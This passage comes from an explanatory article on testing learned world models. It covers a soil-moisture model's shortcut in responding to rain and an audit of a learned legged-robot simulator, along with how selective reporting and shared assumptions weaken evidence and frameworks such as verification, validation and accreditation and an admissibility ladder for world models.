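LandWM's response to the 26 to 28 missed storms can't come from a memory of IMERG's rain, so this is a sharper test than the station correlations. But after missed storms of at least 10 mm, LandWM showed only about a sixth of the wetting that the sensors recorded. The regression's estimate hardly moved, so almost any rise in LandWM's soil moisture counted as closer to the sensor readings.

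Some of that shortfall may be correct. A narrow storm can soak the gauge while leaving most of a 9 km cell dry, in which case the cell's average should rise less than the sensor's reading. Either way, the test shows that satellite measurements can correct LandWM's state. It doesn't test the water balance, because the correction comes from the part of the model that reads those measurements, so the recurrent version might well pass too.

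### Rain on one cell and rain everywhere

Testing the model's response to rain requires adding rain. The same soil can't be observed both with and without a given rainfall, so Li and colleagues used natural storms as a substitute. Rain falls largely regardless of how wet a particular field is, so a storm is something like a natural experiment.

They selected 300 isolated storms at the stations, each lasting no more than one six-hour step, with less than 0.5 mm of rain in the day before and the day after. For each storm, they measured how much the sensor's reading rose. In the models, they added 2.5, 7, 15 or 30 mm of rain to the station's cell during a dry spell and subtracted the output of a run without the added rain.

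Across cases grouped by rainfall and initial soil wetness, LandWM's typical responses had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the sensors'. Its soil also gained less moisture from the same rain when it was already wet, as it should. If the study had stopped there, LandWM's result would have looked convincing and the recurrent version would have looked like a clear failure.

The researchers then added the same rain to every cell at once. For this test, they also trained a third design, whose water-balance network reads only its own cell. The table gives the median rise in soil moisture.

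| | 10–20 mm on one cell | 20–50 mm on one cell | 10–20 mm on every cell | 20–50 mm on every cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LandWM | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Recurrent transition | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| Water balance without neighbours | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| Sensors after natural storms | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.062 | 0.108 |

In the larger storms, the sensors recorded a rise of 0.108, equivalent to 5.4 mm of extra water in the top 5 cm of soil. LandWM was roughly right when the rain fell on one cell, adding 6.4 mm, but far too low when it fell everywhere, adding less than 2 mm. The recurrent version had the opposite problem, adding only 0.1 mm when the rain fell on one cell and 5.6 mm when it fell everywhere.

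Removing all rain had not exposed the fault in the recurrent version. Its SMAP forecasts got worse by nearly as much as LandWM's, which looked like good evidence that it used rain properly. But that change affected the whole region, where the recurrent version works well. The synthetic-world test had the same limitation because it also removed rain everywhere.

LandWM passed that synthetic test as well, overestimating the effect by only 8%, even though its response to regional rain is far too weak in the real data. The synthetic world evidently didn't reproduce whatever led LandWM to learn the wrong rule. A twin experiment gives an exact answer for its own synthetic world, but it can miss mistakes that models make only when trained on real data.

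### How both models learned a shortcut

Real storms cover tens to hundreds of kilometres, so when a cell gets heavy rain, its neighbours nearly always do too. The training data contain almost no cases that would show whether a cell's soil responds to its own rain or to rain across the area, so a network can use either and still forecast well.

The recurrent version learned to respond only to widespread rain. LandWM must respond to rain on a single cell, because its water balance has to account for every millimetre. But its network also takes the neighbouring cells as input, and according to Li and colleagues, it learned to send more of the rain into runoff when those cells are wet too. The water balance doesn't prevent this, since runoff is one of the places the rain can go.

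This explanation fits the version that reads no neighbours, which responds almost equally to both kinds of rain. In the larger storms, however, that version produces only about half the rise seen at the sensors. It also tracks the sensors slightly less well than LandWM, with a typical error of 0.049 against 0.045 once differences in average level are removed. Without neighbours, the model's response no longer depends on storm width, but the model still hasn't learned the right split between soil and runoff.

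Varying the width of the storm could further test the explanation. LandWM's network reads a block of nine cells, so most of the drop in its response should appear as soon as all nine receive rain. Widening the storm beyond that should have much less effect, apart from any due to information carried between cells in the unlabelled numbers. If the response instead kept falling as the storm grew to 20 or 50 cells across, the inclusion of immediate neighbours in the network's input couldn't be the main cause.

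The regional figures for LandWM come from a single training run, which seriously limits confidence in the exact values but matters less for the direction of the error. In that run, the rise after 20–50 mm of rain fell from 0.117 with rain on one cell to 0.035 with rain everywhere. That drop is much larger than the difference of about 0.01 between the three runs in the single-cell test.

The results on ordinary wet days, which use all three runs, support the same conclusion. On 502 station-days with at least 10 mm of rain in 2024, sensor readings rose by a median of 0.051. In rollouts of up to ten days, the recurrent version's predictions rose by 0.045 and LandWM's by 0.026. The recurrent version is therefore the better choice for forecasting how much a typical storm will wet the soil, even though it would be useless for predicting the effect of watering a single cell.

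### How good a substitute is a natural storm?

The sensors' response appears in both halves of the table, but most of the storms that produced it covered many cells. These storms therefore match regional rain better than rain on one cell, which hardly ever happens at this scale. In the single-cell test, LandWM's response to an artificial, isolated storm agrees with the sensors' response to broad, natural storms.

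The comparison is still reasonable if rain 9 km away has little direct effect on how much water a patch of soil absorbs within six hours. That is physically plausible, but it is an assumption. LandWM also had almost no training examples of isolated rain, so its accurate single-cell response may be partly due to luck.

Natural storms also bring cloud and cooler air, whereas the researchers added rain during dry spells and left the rest of the weather unchanged. In addition, a single 30 mm addition stands in for all natural storms between 20 and 50 mm. These differences could explain a gap as small as the one between 0.108 and 0.128, but not a response of 0.002 or a threefold change in LandWM's response when the rain on the station's cell stayed the same.

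Controlled watering would give a cleaner comparison for local rain. Researchers could irrigate a large area with a known amount of water and leave the surrounding land dry. Applying 30 mm to an entire 9 km cell would take over two million tonnes of water, so the experiment would be much more practical with a finer-grid model.

### Drying, deeper soil and the supplied physics

The water balance also implies how the soil should dry, and LandWM did poorly on this with real data. Across 274 dry spells, its average drying time was close to the sensors'. But it did not predict which spells would dry faster, and across stations the order was partly reversed (a rank correlation between −0.33 and −0.40). LandWM's soil dried fastest in the semi-arid west, where the sensors showed the slowest drying. Li and colleagues point out that changes there are small compared with sensor noise, and that one sensor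 may not represent a whole cell, so the mismatch isn't conclusive. Still, individual events on real land do not yet support the good drying times from the synthetic world.

The model fails more clearly in the root zone. Its estimate of water content there had a correlation of only 0.48 with deeper sensors, compared with 0.75 for SMAP Level-4, and its average was far too low. The satellites sense only the top few centimetres, so nothing in training forced this variable to match the water around the roots. The researchers conclude that it acts as a reserve that helps the model get the surface layer right. Despite its name, the variable isn't a measurement of root-zone moisture, and a farmer shouldn't use it to decide when to irrigate.

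LandWM's designers supplied the water balance and the observation formulas, so its success doesn't show that a network would learn the meaning of soil moisture by itself. LandWM did have to learn, among other things, how to divide rain between soil and runoff, and the regional test found the largest error there. The fully neural version is closer to a test of unaided learning. It evidently learned useful information about soil moisture, since a probe recovered soil moisture in the 2025 data with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.57 for a single rain regression fitted to all stations. But finding that information required labels from the sensors.

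All these results come from one preprint, which no other group has replicated, and one region, which Li and colleagues chose partly for its many soil sensors. The observation formulas should be less reliable in dense forest, where plants block more of the soil's signal. The shortcut involving neighbouring cells might also change where most rain comes from small thunderstorms, because the training data would include more storms that wet one cell and miss the next.

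## Deciding what a set of results supports

LandWM gives roughly the right response to rain on one cell and far too weak a response to rain across the region. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. An agency that forecasts how much a regional storm will wet the soil should reject the model. The same fault matters less to someone who wants daily estimates of soil moisture while the satellites keep correcting them. The person judging the evidence should therefore start from the use:

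1. State the decision the model will support, the conditions it will face and the outputs that matter.
2. List what the model must get right about the mechanism for the decision to turn out well.
3. Give each item a test that a plausible wrong mechanism would fail, a baseline to beat and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable error.
4. Record these choices before seeing any results, and report every test afterwards.

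The tolerance should be based on the consequences of an error and stay the same for every model. Co and colleagues, for example, set the thresholds in their robot tests from reference data and applied them to all the models.

### Training a robot inside a simulator

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Controllers learn to walk by practising inside the network for 100 steps at a time, or two seconds of motion. For that use, the list might look like this, with tolerances invented for illustration:

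| What the simulator must get right | Test | Baseline | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of motion | Error after 100 steps on new recordings | Predicting no change | Half the baseline's error |
| The effect of unfamiliar commands | Change the commands from one starting point and compare with a physics simulator | A model that ignores commands | Change in speed within 20% |
| When the robot falls | Share of falls predicted 0.2 seconds ahead | Never predicting a fall | 90% of falls, with few false alarms |

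Checking the simulator one step ahead would be a poor substitute for the test in the top row. When Singh removed 30% of the weights from 25 rebuilt simulators, the simulators kept 90% of their advantage over a no-change forecast at one step but only 39% at 100 steps.

The rebuilt simulators failed to predict most falls. Singh trained them on the recordings released with the original network, in which the robot never falls. They accurately predicted new recordings of walking, but controllers trained inside three of them fell in every episode when Singh tested the controllers in a separate physics simulator. Even when given the robot's true motion up to the moment of prediction, these simulators predicted at most 12% of falls within 0.2 seconds.

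### From results to a diagnosis

The diagnoses in this table are starting points, and each needs the test beside it.

| Results | Likely diagnosis | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the variable, but the designated variable doesn't match it | The information is present, but nothing ties the designated variable to it | Run the same probe on the raw inputs and on an untrained copy, then edit what the probe found |
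| A probe finds the variable, but editing it has no effect | The model ignores the variable or uses another copy of it | Read the variable again in later layers, then edit all the copies together |
| The model is right under one intervention and wrong under another | It relies on something that accompanied the real cause in training | Vary the cause and its usual companion separately |
| Average accuracy is good, but rare transitions are wrong | The data contained too few examples, or the model lacks a rule that common cases don't need | Score rare transitions separately, add examples of one kind and test another kind |
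| The model fails only after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning damaged the mechanism or taught a shortcut | Test the frozen network, then save copies during fine-tuning to find where the failure begins |
| The response has the right pattern but the wrong size | A rule has the right form but a wrong strength | Repeat the intervention at several sizes |
| The next step is accurate, but rollouts drift | Small errors accumulate, or the model loses track of the state | Restart the rollout from the true state at different points |

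Adding examples of a rare event can replace one error with another. Singh trained a new network to predict the physics simulator, using 6 million steps of more varied motion. After extra training, it was more accurate than the original network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet when the original researchers' controller ran inside the new network, the robot fell in 39% of imagined episodes. With the same controller, the robot fell in 1 of 80 episodes in the physics simulator and never inside the original network. Singh traced part of this problem to mistakes in the training setup, so the result doesn't rule out that broader data can help.

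Singh also traced a failure to fine-tuning. Controllers trained inside the original network could walk. Fine-tuning the network on walking data from the physics simulator reduced its short-term errors, but after between 5 and 20 training steps, new controllers trained inside it could no longer walk. At a tenth of the learning rate, this happened between 80 and 160 steps. Adjusted for the smaller steps, the two ranges are similar, which suggests that the distance the weights moved mattered more than the number of steps.

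### When the check itself is wrong

A model with the right mechanism can still fail a check. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, including assumptions about the instruments.

Suppose a mechanism has a 50% chance of being right. A wrong mechanism fails the check 95% of the time, and a right one fails only if the measurement is faulty. If 20% of measurements are faulty, a mechanism that fails the check has a 17% chance of being right. Reducing the share of faulty measurements to 2% lowers that chance to 2%.

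The simplest way to find a faulty measurement is to run the whole test on a case with a known answer. Singh ran the test code on a model that always predicts no change and confirmed that it scored the same as the no-change baseline. Such checks matter because the evaluation code released with the original network gave it each command one step late. An automated judge also needs checking. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) measures how well its judge recognises what a video shows, separately from whether the world model predicted the right outcome.

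Auxiliary assumptions are harder to check. Singh's controllers might have fallen because the physics simulator, which Singh built by hand, was wrong. A rule set in advance therefore required the original researchers' controller to walk in the simulator. It did, so a competent controller can walk there, and the falls are evidence against Singh's controllers. The simulator is still inexact. When Singh replayed recorded commands without letting a controller correct them, it did worse than a no-change forecast after 100 steps.

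If the test failed to bring out what the model can do (an elicitation problem), changing the wording or input format should change the result. If the model still fails after all these checks, and its errors match those of a specific rival mechanism, a wrong mechanism becomes the best explanation. Varying the width of the storm would check this for LandWM.

### One pass out of ten

Suppose a model with the wrong mechanism passes each of ten independent tests with probability 0.2. It fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so it passes at least one with probability 0.89. A researcher who runs all ten tests but publishes only one pass has therefore given very little evidence that the model's mechanism is right.

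In the earlier example, the mechanism had a 0.3 chance of being right, and if it was right, the model would pass each test with probability 0.9. A pass on one test chosen in advance raises the chance that the mechanism is right to 0.66. Learning only that the model passed at least one of ten tests raises it to 0.32.

Leaving out the failures can even reverse what the results support. The right mechanism should pass about nine of the ten tests, and exactly five passes and five failures are about 18 times as likely with a wrong model as with the right one. A paper that reports only the five passes may still look convincing, because a wrong model would pass five or more tests only about 3% of the time.

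Selection can also happen within one test, when a researcher tries several layers, cutoffs or training runs and reports the best result. Registering the decision rule beforehand makes this easier to detect. Singh registered a rule that allowed "not settled" as a verdict. One question was whether simulators with smaller errors after 100 steps produce controllers that walk better. Across 19 simulators, the rank correlation was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show either that accuracy helps or that it makes no difference.

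A researcher can still register a bad measure. In an earlier comparison of nine simulators, Singh registered a score based on the robot's reward. The two most damaged simulators ranked third and fourth because their controllers kept the robot standing still, so it never fell. Singh then introduced a score for following the commanded speed, and readers can see from the registered rule that this change came after the results. Singh kept the registrations in a private record of the project's code, so a public registry would be better evidence of their dates.

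### Tests that share an assumption

Suppose 20% of wrong models pass each of the ten tests. If the tests are independent, about one wrong model in 10 million passes all ten. Now suppose the tests share an assumption, and one wrong model in ten passes every test because of it, while the others pass each test 11% of the time. The pass rate for each test is still about 20%, but about one wrong model in ten now passes all ten. Adding an eleventh test with the same assumption would not change that.

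The rain tests on LandWM and its recurrent version show how this happens. Besides removing the rain, Li and colleagues replaced it with another year's rain and shuffled it in time. The table shows how much the SMAP forecast error rose.

| Change to the rain | LandWM | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|
| No rain | 3.31 | 2.98 |
| Rain from another year | 2.65 | 2.50 |
| Rain shuffled in time | 1.40 | 1.42 |

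All three changes, including removing the rain, affected the whole region, so none of them revealed the recurrent version's failure to respond to rain on a single cell. Together, the three tests give little more evidence about the response to local rain than one of them would.

A different data source usually adds more. When Li and colleagues gave LandWM only CYGNSS measurements during the test, its median correlation with the soil sensors was 0.80, compared with 0.82 when it received both CYGNSS and SMAP data, so the match doesn't depend on receiving SMAP data during the test. The two results still share some assumptions, because LandWM was trained on data from both sources and both observation formulas depend on how water changes the soil's electrical properties.

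Overlapping samples create the same problem. The robot recording contains 9,609 usable 40-step windows, but only 20 separate stretches long enough for Singh's 368-step test, and the main comparison used four of those. If two simulators were equally good, one or the other would win on all four stretches by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴).

### How a held-out variable gets used up

Suppose Li and colleagues tried new designs until LandWM's response to regional rain matched the soil sensors. They would then have fitted the model to the sensors' response. Another match would be weak evidence for the new rules, because a model that sends too little rain into runoff and drains too much from the surface layer could produce the same rise in soil moisture.

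Sensor readings from a new year would help rule out a lucky fit, but they would still measure the same variable. A better test would check another prediction of the revised rules, such as how much runoff reaches streams, if nobody had used stream measurements to design or choose the model.

Choosing between finished models by their scores also makes those scores weaker evidence. If 20 equally good models have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.037 too high on average. A mismatch with the variable already used can still rule out a revised model, but a match no longer counts as a successful prediction.

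### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers have a formal process for deciding when to rely on a simulation. The US Department of Defense, in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), requires three kinds of judgment:

- **Verification** checks that the simulation does what its developers specified.
- **Validation** measures how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use.
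- **Accreditation** is the official decision to accept it for that use.

Catchment model B would pass verification if its code solved the two equations correctly. It could pass validation for predicting tomorrow's flow, and a flood-warning office could then accredit it for that purpose. A water authority should not accredit it for deciding whether to seal a leak, because the flow record doesn't show whether there is one.

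The Department of Defense requires a record of the model's version, intended use, acceptance criteria, data sources and limitations, and of who made the decision. It also bases the amount of checking on the risk. Recording the version is especially important for a learned model, because 20 steps of fine-tuning made the robot simulator unfit for training controllers.

Nobody can write a full specification of what a neural network should compute, so verification has to focus on the code and data. Before training any model, Singh confirmed that the rebuilt code gave the same outputs and training gradients as the released code. Singh also found that 352 of the 9,961 training windows joined the end of one episode to the start of the next. Training on them caused no measurable harm here, but such windows can carry test data into training.

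### The admissibility ladder

This process assumes that engineers can check a simulator against known physics or recorded data. A world model that generates new scenes may have no recording to check them against. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for world models used to test other systems. A model has to meet each level before it can qualify for the next.

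| Level | Required evidence | What a test inside the model can then support |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing about the tested system |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results | Still nothing, because the responses may be physically wrong |
| L2, envelope-declared | Responses hold within stated conditions and a stated rollout length, and the model refuses inputs outside those limits | Conclusions within the limits |
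| L3, failure-attributable | A method separates the world model's failures from the tested system's | An explanation of failures outside the limits, but no safety conclusion there |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Results in the model correlate with real results within the limits | Evidence that the tested system is safe within the limits |

Oefinger and colleagues applied L0, L1 and part of L2 to two driving models, Vista and Epona. They commanded manoeuvres in 400 clips and used another network to recover the car's path from each generated video. This network's average error on real clips was 0.77 m.

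Vista scored better on two of the three measures of video realism, but Epona followed commands better. Vista's videos showed the commanded manoeuvre 33% of the time and Epona's 54%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Vista's average error stayed within half a lane width for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds.

The pass mark for L1 is low because a model only has to beat guessing. Vista passed even though only 8% of its videos ended within 3 m of the commanded position. The L2 measurement compared the generated path with the command, not with how a real car would respond, so it doesn't establish physical accuracy. Neither model had a tested method for refusing unfamiliar inputs.

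No one seems to have published an application of the full ladder, but some studies have collected evidence similar to L4. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym, in which the ranking of robot controllers could match their ranking in reality. *PrimeSim* compared eight controllers with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0% and ranked them exactly as a standard robot simulator did, with an average gap of 2.8 percentage points. This result doesn't meet L4 because the comparison was with a simulator, not the real world. A high rank correlation can also hide errors that matter. Another world model in the same comparison reached a rank correlation of 0.90 but underestimated the three best controllers by 12 to 18 percentage points.

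Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the levels are sufficient or in the right order. The ladder is also for testing a finished controller, not training one. Training differs because it can search for situations where the simulator's errors increase the reward.

### Errors that spread to other systems

An error in a learned simulator can affect every system that learns inside it. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief from July 2026, Zhang, Wald and colleagues warn that safety certificates and decisions based on the simulator can inherit the error too. In their example, a model understates the risk of skidding in rain, so a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and then pass a safety test in the same model.

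On a level road, a car's braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed and μ is the coefficient of friction between its tyres and the road. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a simulator with μ = 0.7 gives about 45 m. If the real road is wet and has μ = 0.4, the car needs about 80 m. A car that learned in the simulator to brake 50 m before an obstacle would stop in time in every simulated test at that speed, but would hit the obstacle on the real road.

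In a small example from Singh's audit, choosing controllers by the reward they earned inside their own learned simulators would have favored three that failed over one that could walk. Controllers from three rebuilt simulators earned average rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while the original network's controller earned 2.07. In the separate physics simulator, the first three fell in every episode, and the original network's controller fell in 10% of episodes.

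*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that the same learned model can now be used both to train a controller and to evaluate it. Evaluating the controller in an independently built simulator is safer, but only if that simulator doesn't share the learned model's errors. Two simulators trained on the same dry-road recordings might both underestimate skidding.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for approving a world model for safety-critical use, and they call for continued field testing. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a response to the brief, places responsibility on whoever deploys the system. It says they should know, before using the system, where the simulator stops being reliable and who can halt the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. Both sources make policy arguments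 and do not measure how often errors spread.

### Validation for a use and the true mechanism

Validation for a stated use covers a limited set of conditions and outputs, so an engineer can finish it. Establishing the true mechanism is a stronger aim, because the model should also be right about interventions that nobody listed. Tests can rule out particular alternative mechanisms, but they can't show that none remain.

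A model may achieve either accurate prediction or the right mechanism without the other. Catchment model B predicts flow correctly through the wrong mechanism. The orbit network that represented force better made less accurate forecasts than the other network, so a model with a better mechanism may still not predict accurately enough for a particular use.

Showing that a model has the right mechanism matters most when nobody can test its intended use directly. For example, engineers can't observe enough dam failures to test a model's predictions of them, so the case for the model has to rest partly on evidence about its rules, such as those for how pressure builds behind the wall and how cracks grow, gathered under conditions that people can test safely.

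Even then, the engineer needs to know only the parts of the mechanism that affect the decision. For example, a water authority can decide whether to seal a leak without knowing how water moves through each pore in the ground.
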